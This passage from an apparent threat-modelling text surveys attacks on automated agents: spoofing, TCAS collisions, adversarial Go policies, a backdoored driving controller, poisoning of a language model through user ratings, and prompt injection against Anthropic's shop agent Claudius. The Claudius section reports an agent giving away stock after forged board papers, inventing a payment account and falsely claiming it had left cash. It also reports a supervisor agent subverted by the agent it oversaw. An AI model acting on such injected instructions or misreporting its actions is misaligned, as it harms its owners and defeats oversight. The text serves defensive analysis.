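The joint report gives the selling program a central role, and the fund company's history provides some evidence for this. The company had sold 75,000 contracts once before in the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

The program's sales were still a small part of the trading. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, an average of about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate, while prices were rising. The same rule did no visible harm once buyers had returned, so the state of the market seems to have mattered at least as much as the program.

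Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash of 6 May. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's own trading records, concluded that they did not cause it and that they traded that day as they had on the three days before. Trading as usual could still have done harm, because a fixed rule that works well in a busy market can make things worse in a thin one. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, found "no one culprit", which fits the evidence fairly well.

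In 2015 the CFTC charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders the trader intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply and demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes what he admitted. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best price on offer, and moved them whenever the market moved so that hardly anyone could accept them. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all offers to sell.

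The court order says that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Other traders may already have reacted to them by selling or by withdrawing offers to buy, but the court order does not measure that reaction. He also admitted to manipulating the same market on at least 11 other days, and there was no comparable crash on any of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail because he had helped the government find other cheats.

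It is probably best to treat Sarao as one more pressure on a market already close to failing. For a threat model, his method matters more than his share of the blame. Other people's trading rules use standing orders as an input, just as the fund's program used volume, and he could change those orders at very little cost. An analyst who has obtained a rule should therefore note who can change each of its inputs and what it costs them.

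### How a collision-avoidance system chooses its advice

Conflicts between a rule and people's instructions can start without anyone intending harm. Suppose the organisers of the ring ask everybody to stay within 4 metres of the car ahead. The person in the cruise-control car presses the accelerator to close the gap. When they let go, the car is 1.5 metres too close by its own rule and slows at 0.3 m/s², and the driver behind can't see why. In aviation, a conflict of this kind contributed to a collision in 2002 that killed 71 people.

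The machine involved was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have to carry. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is about to come too close, advises the pilots to climb or descend. It doesn't fly the aircraft, so it prevents a collision only if a pilot acts on the advice. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it chooses:

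1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass.
2. If they will pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks whichever gives more vertical separation.
3. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation.

In each projection, the pilot starts to respond after exactly five seconds. Suppose that two aircraft at the same height will pass in 25 seconds, and the advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the aircraft reached that speed instantly, a pilot who responded after five seconds would descend 500 feet before the aircraft passed. One who responded after ten seconds would descend 375 feet, which is less than the 400 feet required in an example from Katz and colleagues. Because the system picks the mildest advisory that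 works, it leaves little margin for a slow pilot.

Even so, Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft carries it. They also report that its rule, which engineers based on 1990s traffic, has produced many unnecessary alerts as the skies have become busier. The rule is difficult to change because it consists of a great many if-then statements, and a small change to one can affect the risk of collision in ways that are hard to predict.

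### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes in detail the last 50 seconds before the collision.

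| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Air traffic controller starts to order a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
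| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller misses it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller's order came too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft. They would probably still have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if TCAS had been silent and the Boeing had stayed level. The two systems of advice failed in combination because TCAS had no information about the controller's order, and its advice to the Boeing made sense only if the Tupolev climbed. The controller couldn't see what TCAS had advised and could only have heard about it by radio, while he was also handling a third aircraft on another frequency.

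The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. According to the BFU, the international rules and the manufacturer's instructions were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The design of TCAS was less ambiguous. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as observing that the only procedure it allows for after an advisory is to follow it.

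The BFU also found ordinary failings on the ground. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

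Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. It is useful to check any machine that advises people for conflicts with other sources of instructions. For each instruction the machine can give, the analyst writes down who else might be instructing the same person at that moment, which instruction takes priority, and whether each source can find out about the other. At Überlingen, the manuals differed on whether TCAS or the controller took priority, and neither could find out about the other's instruction.

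### ACAS X and a model of the pilot

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) records that RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted it in September 2018. Its engineers state what they want to avoid and how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer works out the best advice for each situation in advance. Nobody writes the resulting rules line by line, but they don't change in flight, so they are still fixed rules in a threat model.

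Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, show how research of this kind handles the pilot. They replace the fixed five-second delay with a chance of one in six that the pilot responds in each second, starting when the advisory appears. The probability of a delay of $d$ seconds is then

$$P(D=d)=\frac16\left(\frac56\right)^{d},\qquad d=0,1,2,\dots$$

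The average is still five seconds, but about 13% of pilots take longer than ten. If the advice changes, a pilot has a one in four chance each second of responding to the new advice, which gives an average of three seconds. In the fuller of the two models, a pilot who is already climbing when the advice changes to "descend" keeps climbing until they respond.

The computer then calculates the expected cost of each piece of advice $a$ in each situation $s$, where $k$ is the number of seconds until the aircraft's horizontal paths meet:

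$$J_k(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

$C$ is the immediate cost, and the sum is the average cost of what follows if the system gives the best advice from then on. Coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically costs 1, and a first advisory costs 0.01, so the system would give up to 100 needless alerts to prevent one near-collision. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ includes the uncertainty about how the pilot will respond. In flight, the system can't directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so it estimates the probability from the aircraft's vertical speed and uses it to weight the costs. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for giving no advisory and 0.055 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent.

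If the pilot model includes a tendency to keep following old instructions, the computed rule reverses a bad advisory in more situations, to give pilots time to switch. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report that rules computed with such a model are significantly more robust than rules computed for a fixed response.

However, they are only as good as the model of the pilot. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises the general concern that the model may not represent the real world well enough. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, point out that pilots respond differently in different encounters, and that simulations that leave this out may underestimate the risk. The one-in-six chance is the same in every encounter. The published model allows for a pilot who is slow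 or is still following earlier advice, but not for one who follows a controller's orders to do the opposite, as happened at Überlingen.

Because the rule is fixed, testers can take their time searching it for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near-collision. An attacker with a copy of the rule could run the same search.

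### False aircraft

A fixed rule responds to a false input as it would to a real one. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory on two weaknesses in the system. An attacker with suitable radio equipment could make aircraft that don't exist appear on a cockpit display, and might trigger advice to avoid them. In aircraft with older transponders, an attacker could also switch off the avoidance advice. Airlines can fix the second weakness by moving to ACAS X or upgrading the transponder, but CISA lists no fix for the first.

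The evidence for a practical threat is limited. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that researchers triggered false alerts in certified equipment of the kind that airliners carry. CISA still considers an attack unlikely outside a laboratory because it requires very specific conditions, and the agency knew of no public case. After false alerts in aircraft near Washington, OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and dispatchers, said an attack that disables TCAS's advice was theoretically possible, but it found no sign that anyone had ever carried one out.

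These weaknesses also affect the lesson from Überlingen, that pilots must follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The rule spares crews from having to choose between conflicting orders in a few seconds, but it also gives a false advisory priority over a controller who can see on radar that nothing is there. The rule is almost certainly still right, because confusion between crews and controllers has killed people and false advisories from an attacker are not known to have done so. An analyst should still record the rule as a dependency, and review it if the radio equipment for such an attack becomes cheaper or easier to use.

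## Finding attacks made of ordinary moves

An attacker needs radio equipment to show a pilot a false aircraft, but a driver on the ring may need only his pedals, if he uses them in a way that was absent from the learned car's training. Standen and colleagues expected such natural adversarial examples to be the least effective kind of attack. That now looks doubtful, because an attack made entirely of legal moves in the board game Go won about 97% of games against a superhuman program, and a person learned to carry it out by hand.

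Gleave, Dennis and colleagues drew attention to such attacks in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). They trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle or to get past one another. Some of the attackers won by lying on the ground in odd postures, which made the other robot stumble even though nothing was blocking its way. The original robots did much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from them. However, these robots were not very good at their games to begin with, so a more skilled agent might have been immune.

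### Setting limits on the attacker

An analyst can look for such attacks in three steps.

1. Fix what the attacker wants, what he knows about the agent, how many participants he controls and how much risk he accepts.
2. Train an adversary, a learning agent that plays the attacker's part, within those limits.
3. Show a person what the adversary found, and see whether the person can do it too.

Without limits, the search can return a trivial attack. On a single-lane ring, an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught can stop the traffic by parking. The more interesting attackers want to stop the traffic without getting caught.

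If the agent under attack doesn't change while the adversary practises, the adversary can treat everyone else as part of the environment, just as the machines did with the people in $\tilde T$. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big]\le C$$

Here $r$ measures progress towards the attacker's goal, $c$ measures the downside for the attacker himself, such as the chance of a collision or an alarm, and $C$ is the most he will accept. An adversary that wins 60% of the time shows that the agent can lose at least that often. A search that finds no attack is only weak evidence that none exists, because a longer search or a different starting point might have succeeded.

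The third step is easy to skip. A program can act ten times a second for days, while a driver needs most of a second to react and has to take breaks. The analyst can save effort by delaying the adversary's observations and adding noise to its actions during training, so that it only finds attacks that still work when the attacker is somewhat slow and imprecise, as a person would be.

### How KataGo loses

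In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. Players measure its search in visits per move, and more visits make it stronger.

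Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to win against the Go program KataGo. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights. The attacker controlled one player and faced no penalty for losing a game.

The adversary started with random play. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. At first it would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against an early version. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

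The researchers' first adversary used only 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won on the count. They then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and that adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a stranger attack. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

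KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attack at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, which is how Wang and colleagues could tell that it had found a weakness in KataGo rather than just become a better player.

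Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. Simple tricks, such as mirroring KataGo's moves or playing along the edge of the board, rarely worked once the researchers had barred early passing. Years of friendly use are therefore poor evidence of how an agent will perform against someone trying to make it fail.

### A person repeats the attack

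Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional expect to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same attack against several other Go programs.

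The attack suits people because it relies on a plan rather than long calculation. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results. Pelrine needed to understand four steps: build the inner group, lure the program around it, close the outer circle, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

An attacker can also succeed with less access than the adversary had in training. Pelrine never saw the internals of the program on the server and had played few games against it. Someone with a copy of a similar agent can search it for a weakness, then try that weakness on an agent they can't inspect. Pelrine adapted to new programs much better than the trained adversary did. Without further practice, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

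### Three defences and their win rates

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the attack already under way as starting points for a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. First, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. They also tried a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches and might therefore misjudge a large loop. So they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries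 against each defence.

| Defence | What the new attack does | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Captures a loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Captures a larger, longer loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captures a loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
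| The same | Captures a stretched loop | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Captures a stretched loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a loop on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4% is evidence that the defences helped. After nine rounds, an attacker who started without the intermediate adversaries could beat the program only when the program searched little. Each version also beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time, so defending against a known attack is fairly easy. But the programs failed to learn the general idea of a loop, which amateurs pick up easily and which makes the variants in the table look nearly the same to a human player.

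The transformer's losses suggest that the type of network isn't the cause of the vulnerability. The transformer became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original attack as it trained. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself has little incentive to explore positions it would never create. The learned car on the ring may have the same problem, because it trained among 21 copies of one formula.

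The attack with the two stones took 6% of the computing used to train its target, and the stretched loop took less than 5%. The attack on the transformer took much more, at 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 to train the program itself. A human expert could repeat both the attacks on KataGo's own defence and the one on the transformer.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 may well resist the attacks in the table, since its developers add known attacks to the positions the networks train on. But no published test seems to show that any of these newer networks withstands an adversary trained specifically against it. Until a test shows this, anyone writing a threat model should probably assume that the networks are vulnerable to such an adversary.

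It is less clear how much of this applies to driving. Go ought to favour the defender, because the rules limit each player to one legal move at a time and the program is far better than its opponents. But Go also favours the attacker in ways that traffic does not, because the attacker can see the whole board, think for minutes and lose as often as he likes. Learned driving systems probably have hidden weaknesses too, but these may be harder for a person to find and exploit.

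### A driver who sets off a backdoor

In the closest road-traffic experiment, the attacker starts with an advantage. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) simulated a ring much like the one in this example, 230 metres long with 21 cars. One car had a learned controller that observed that car and the one ahead, and the Intelligent Driver Model drove the rest.

Before the car goes into use, the attacker mixes 800 false examples with 80,000 genuine ones, retrains the car's learned controller on the mixture and supplies the result to the user. Later he drives just ahead of the car and brings about a combination of speeds and distance that matches the false examples. The attack needs the earlier tampering, since the untampered controller drove sensibly in the same situations.

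| | Attack that causes a jam | Attack that causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Learned car's speed | 3.99 m/s | 3.99 m/s |
| Attacker's speed | 3.64 m/s | 2.23 m/s |
| Distance between them | 13.45 m | 2.17 m |
| Untampered controller | Accelerates at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² |
| Tampered controller | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.78 m/s² |

In the right-hand column, the learned car gains 1.76 metres on the attacker in one second from the difference in speed and another 0.39 from accelerating, for a total of 2.15 metres. That is almost exactly the gap, and the simulated car did hit the attacker one second later. The attacker wants this crash because insurers usually blame the driver behind. The attack worked in all 20 runs with different starting conditions. In the left-hand column, stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds and some cars came to a halt.

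Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. When nobody triggered it, the tampered controller scored 468.2 on average and the untampered one 469.2. Wang and colleagues also tried two methods that look for poisoned examples standing apart from the rest, and neither could separate them. They had chosen triggers that resemble everyday traffic for exactly this reason. (Smoothing the controller's observations is another possible defence, and belongs with the choice of defences.)

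That resemblance is also a problem for the attacker. A slow car two metres ahead is common in a jam, so a harmless driver might set off the crash by accident and expose the tampering. The runs without a trigger lasted only 400 seconds each, too short to show how often this would happen.

The driver in these runs was a simulated car held at a chosen speed. A human driver would have to be travelling at about 8 km/h when the gap closes to two metres. The false examples centred on a slightly lower speed and a slightly larger gap than those in the table, so the controller tolerates some error. A patient driver could probably manage it after a few attempts, though nobody seems to have tried. Whoever supplies or retrains the controller is the more urgent entry in the threat model, because the driver cannot carry out the attack without that person's help.

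### Attackers who take no part in the task

Attacking KataGo required playing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether neutral agents could do the same damage. These agents share an environment with the victims but are neither allies nor opponents in the victims' task. The researchers tested them in battles from the video game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator.

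An outsider doesn't know what reward the victims are pursuing and sees only part of what happens. The researchers therefore scored the adversaries on two visible signs of failure, harm to the victims and delay to their task. During training, the adversaries were given the outcome only when an episode ended. A second neural network learned to divide that outcome into estimated scores for each step, based on what the adversaries could see.

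| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victims and three adversaries | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim and three adversaries | 72% | 28% |

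Peng and colleagues summarise this as a fall to 10% or less everywhere, but the two driving results do not support that. "Neutral" is also imprecise in traffic, because every car affects its neighbours. On a motorway with eight cars, three of them hostile, simple obstruction might explain much of the drop. A repeat of the test should include three cars that drive at random, to measure how much the training adds. Still, the results are a reason not to leave participants off the list just because they have no stake in the task.

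The researchers then tried several defences. In one StarCraft battle, they retrained the victims against three fixed adversaries. The victims' success under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without any attack it fell from 95% to 35%. If an attacker is present in a fraction $q$ of battles, retraining pays only when

$$0.80\,q+0.35\,(1-q) > 0.95\,(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 43%. Few owners expect an attack that often.

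They also tried two published methods. CAMP protects agents against tampering with their observations, and PATROL trains an agent to withstand an adversarial policy in a two-player contest.

| Defence | Task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMP | One soldier against one | 100% | 6% |
| CAMP | Intersection | 82% | 44% |
| PATROL | One soldier against one | 98% | 82% |
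| PATROL, after the attacker retrains with a different number of adversaries | One soldier against one | 98% | 38% |

CAMP made almost no difference in the battle, as one might expect, since the adversaries never altered the victim's observations. It helped somewhat more at the intersection, where success under attack was 28% without it. PATROL worked until the attacker changed the number of adversaries. As in Go, the defence worked against the attack it was prepared for, but a new round of training by the attacker undid much of the benefit. A threat model should therefore state how many participants an attacker controls, since there is little reason to trust a defence against three adversaries when it has only been tested against one.

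### Traffic cones and empty taxis

People have organised attacks on driverless cars without training a model. In the summer of 2023, shortly before California's regulators voted on letting Cruise and Waymo expand their paid taxi services, a group called Safe Street Rebel spread videos showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless taxi. The car detected an obstacle, entered its fail-safe mode and waited for somebody to remove the cone. The companies called this vandalism, while the group described it as a protest against testing such cars on public streets.

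Putting a cone on a car's bonnet requires no break-in and no skill, though it is not an ordinary traffic move. It also exploits a response that engineers had good reason to build in, since a car should not drive off with something unexplained on its bonnet. The attackers found this attack by experiment, but a designer could have found it by working backwards from the car's harmful responses.

In 2025 the San Francisco programmer Riley Walz came closer to an attack made of permitted acts. By his own account, about 50 people gathered at a long dead-end street in the city and ordered Waymo taxis at once. The cars filled the street, and nobody got in. Walz wrote that Waymo responded by suspending pickups in the immediate area until the next morning. He called it a prank and compared it to the floods of requests that attackers use to bring down websites.

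Each taxi order was valid, and a single no-show is a minor nuisance. The harm came from the number and timing of the orders. An analyst who examines each participant separately will miss this, much as an exchange that checked Navinder Sarao's sell orders one by one would have seen only valid orders. The usual security assumption that attackers collude was too pessimistic for distracted drivers, but it fits well here. Finding 50 people willing to fill a street with empty taxis for fun also takes little money or expertise.

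### When the agent learns from the attack

In all these cases the agent's policy stays fixed while it is in use. If the agent learns online, an attacker can also change the policy itself. His moves produce observations and rewards, which the agent stores as experience and uses to update its policy. Ordinary moves then become a form of poisoning, although the attacker never touches the training data directly. The damage remains after he leaves, and if many cars share one policy, it may spread to cars he never met.

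The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive, and within a day it was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The example is slightly muddled because Tay posted some of the worst messages when users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning.

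Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a cleaner version in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). Many companies use customers' ratings to retrain their language models. In the experiment, a single user could only write prompts and mark answers as good or bad. The user asked the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then approved the false answers and rejected the true ones. After retraining on these ratings, the model was more likely to give the false answer to people who had asked an innocent question. The user had injected a fact that the model's owner never approved, using the same buttons as everybody else. (Attacks that work through the wording of a message are a separate matter.)

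Peng and colleagues' retraining shows that learning from an attacker can harm an agent even if the attacker isn't trying to teach it anything. Their victims learned to cope with three hostile agents but became much worse at the job they had been good at. An agent that retrained itself every night on the day's experience could get worse in the same way after a week of attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update an agent while attackers are still looking for a weakness, which might help in Go. But the updates would also give a patient attacker another way to attack, so the owner would have to check each one before the agent uses it.

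### One hostile driver on the ring

The next case has one hostile driver among the 20 on the ring. The learned car still follows the cruise-control car, whose invented settings are unchanged. The analyst's assumptions about the hostile driver mostly determine what he can achieve.

The attacker first chooses where to drive. Suppose he drives just ahead of the cruise-control car and varies his speed in a 19-second cycle, which the cruise control enlarges by 18%. Anywhere else on the ring, he would have less control over the speed changes that reach the learned car.

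The next assumption is how much risk the attacker accepts. Suppose he wants to avoid setting off the organisers' alarm, which goes off at any acceleration above 0.5 m/s². In a 19-second cycle, he can then vary his speed by 1.5 m/s in each direction, and a variation of about 1.8 m/s reaches the learned car. In an eight-second cycle with the same limit, only about 0.3 m/s reaches the car. The slower cycle therefore has five times the effect.

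Even so, the car ahead of the learned car only slows from 3.5 to about 1.7 m/s. To bring it to a standstill he would have to accelerate and brake at about 1 m/s². That would set off the alarm, if the organisers still pay attention to it after so many false ones. (These figures stretch a calculation meant for small variations, and are rough.)

Knowing the learned controller helps the attacker less than one might expect. With a copy of it, he could train an adversary at home and might find a more harmful attack than a slow rhythm. Without a copy, he can still test rhythms on the track. If each trial takes five cycles of about 19 seconds, he can run nearly 40 in an hour. His main difficulty is seeing the result without an accomplice further back.

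If the hostile driver's goal is a crash, the ring is much safer, because the learned car has more than enough room to stop if its controller brakes. A tampered controller may accelerate instead, but the driver would still find the trigger hard to reach from two cars ahead. Although the cruise control made the slow rhythm worse, here it protects the learned car. When the hostile driver slows, the cruise control takes several seconds to follow, and the learned car would normally slow down too before the gap became short enough.

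The last assumption concerns whether the learned car is still learning. Suppose that once per lap it moves its preferred gap 2% of the way towards the gap that the latest braking seemed to require. Normal driving requires 5.5 metres, but the hostile driver brakes in a way that requires 11. After 34 laps, or about 37 minutes, the learned car has moved halfway, and its preferred gap is 8.25 metres. If it eventually keeps a gap of 11 metres, the other 21 cars have less room and everybody drives about 8% slower. The hostile driver has broken no rule, and the effect remains after he leaves, until gentler driving slowly reverses it.

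He can do this because nobody can overtake on a single-lane ring, so the learned car stays behind him and his driving affects everything it observes ahead. On an open road, with 1,000 cars pooling their experience and one of them behind him, he would shift the preferred gap by about half a centimetre. To shift it further he would need other people to join in, and events in San Francisco have shown that such people aren't hard to find.

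## Finding attacks made of messages and false identities

The hostile driver on the ring can affect the learned car only through the car in front of it. If the learned car took instructions in ordinary language, he could tell it to stop, claim to be its engineer, or report a crash that never happened. Agents built on language models are vulnerable to these attacks because they use the same language as the people around them, so anyone who can reach such an agent can try to instruct it, persuade it or pose as someone it obeys. The agent can do the same to people through its own messages.

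A language model receives its owner's instructions, a customer's question and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and has to work out which of them to act on. A cruise control doesn't have this problem because it takes orders only from a few buttons. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider plants text that an agent then follows as an instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness as a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug.

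### Drawing who can message whom

An analyst can look for these attacks in three steps.

1. Draw an arrow from each participant to everyone it can send a message to. Shared documents and web pages count if an agent reads them.
2. Mark the arrows along which a message can lead to an action, such as a payment, a deleted file or a changed price.
3. For each marked arrow, write down how the recipient knows who sent the message, whether that sender may ask for the action, and where the content came from.

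The drawing soon gets crowded when radio messages are added. On the ring, each car mainly responds to the one ahead, which makes 22 arrows. If every car could radio every other car, there would be 22 × 21, or 462. Only 21 of these lead to the learned car. Even if it were the only machine that acted on radio messages, the other arrows would still matter, because a driver who hears a false warning may brake or repeat it.

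The three parts of the last step are easy to confuse. A recipient may know who is writing but be wrong about what that person is allowed to decide. Or a trusted colleague may sincerely repeat something false. If the analyst writes only "staff login" next to an arrow, the threat model will miss both cases.

### A shop run by an agent

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that builds businesses for agents to run, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, was a version of Anthropic's model Claude. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people restocked the fridge.

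Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version of its agent, Claudius, lost money and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Claudius could also lose money without hostile customers. Anthropic's report on the first phase says that Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and that it failed to accept an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online.

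In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic used newer models, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which seems to have helped most.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

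None of these changes added a new defence against manipulation, and staff still manipulated the shop. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the supervisor. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The experimenters had to take back control and give it to the supervisor.

### Forged board papers

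In November 2025 the experiment moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for about three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the results in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of Claudius followed its rules when only a few colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule, and all prices fell to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. At that point it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

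After a week, Anthropic switched to a newer model and added the supervisor. This version refused discounts for a while. Then Katherine Long, the journalist who had invented the Soviet machine, produced a forged document about the shop's legal status and forged notes of a board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended the supervisor's approval powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told the supervisor, which eventually accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

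| Message | Result | What the recipient could and couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague tells Claudius that charging breaks a company rule | All prices fall to zero | Who was writing, but not whether the rule existed |
| Long shows Claudius the board's decision | Claudius takes it to the supervisor | Who was showing it, but not who wrote it |
| Claudius reports the decision to the supervisor | Everything is free | That the message came from Claudius, but not whether there was a board |
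| Claudius tells a colleague that it has left cash beside the machine | She searches for the money | That the message came from Claudius, which had no means of leaving cash anywhere |

Better identity checks would have made little difference, because the journalists did not have to hide their names. The agents failed to establish what a journalist was allowed to decide. The supervisor was also a weaker safeguard than it looked, because it learned of the coup from the agent it was supposed to control.

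Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversations piled up. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that agents do well with a single task but get "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. If this is right, the number of messages is part of the attack, and a test with only three customers won't reveal it. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, so the newsroom's results probably overstate how easily customers could fool those versions.

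### Six agents and twenty researchers

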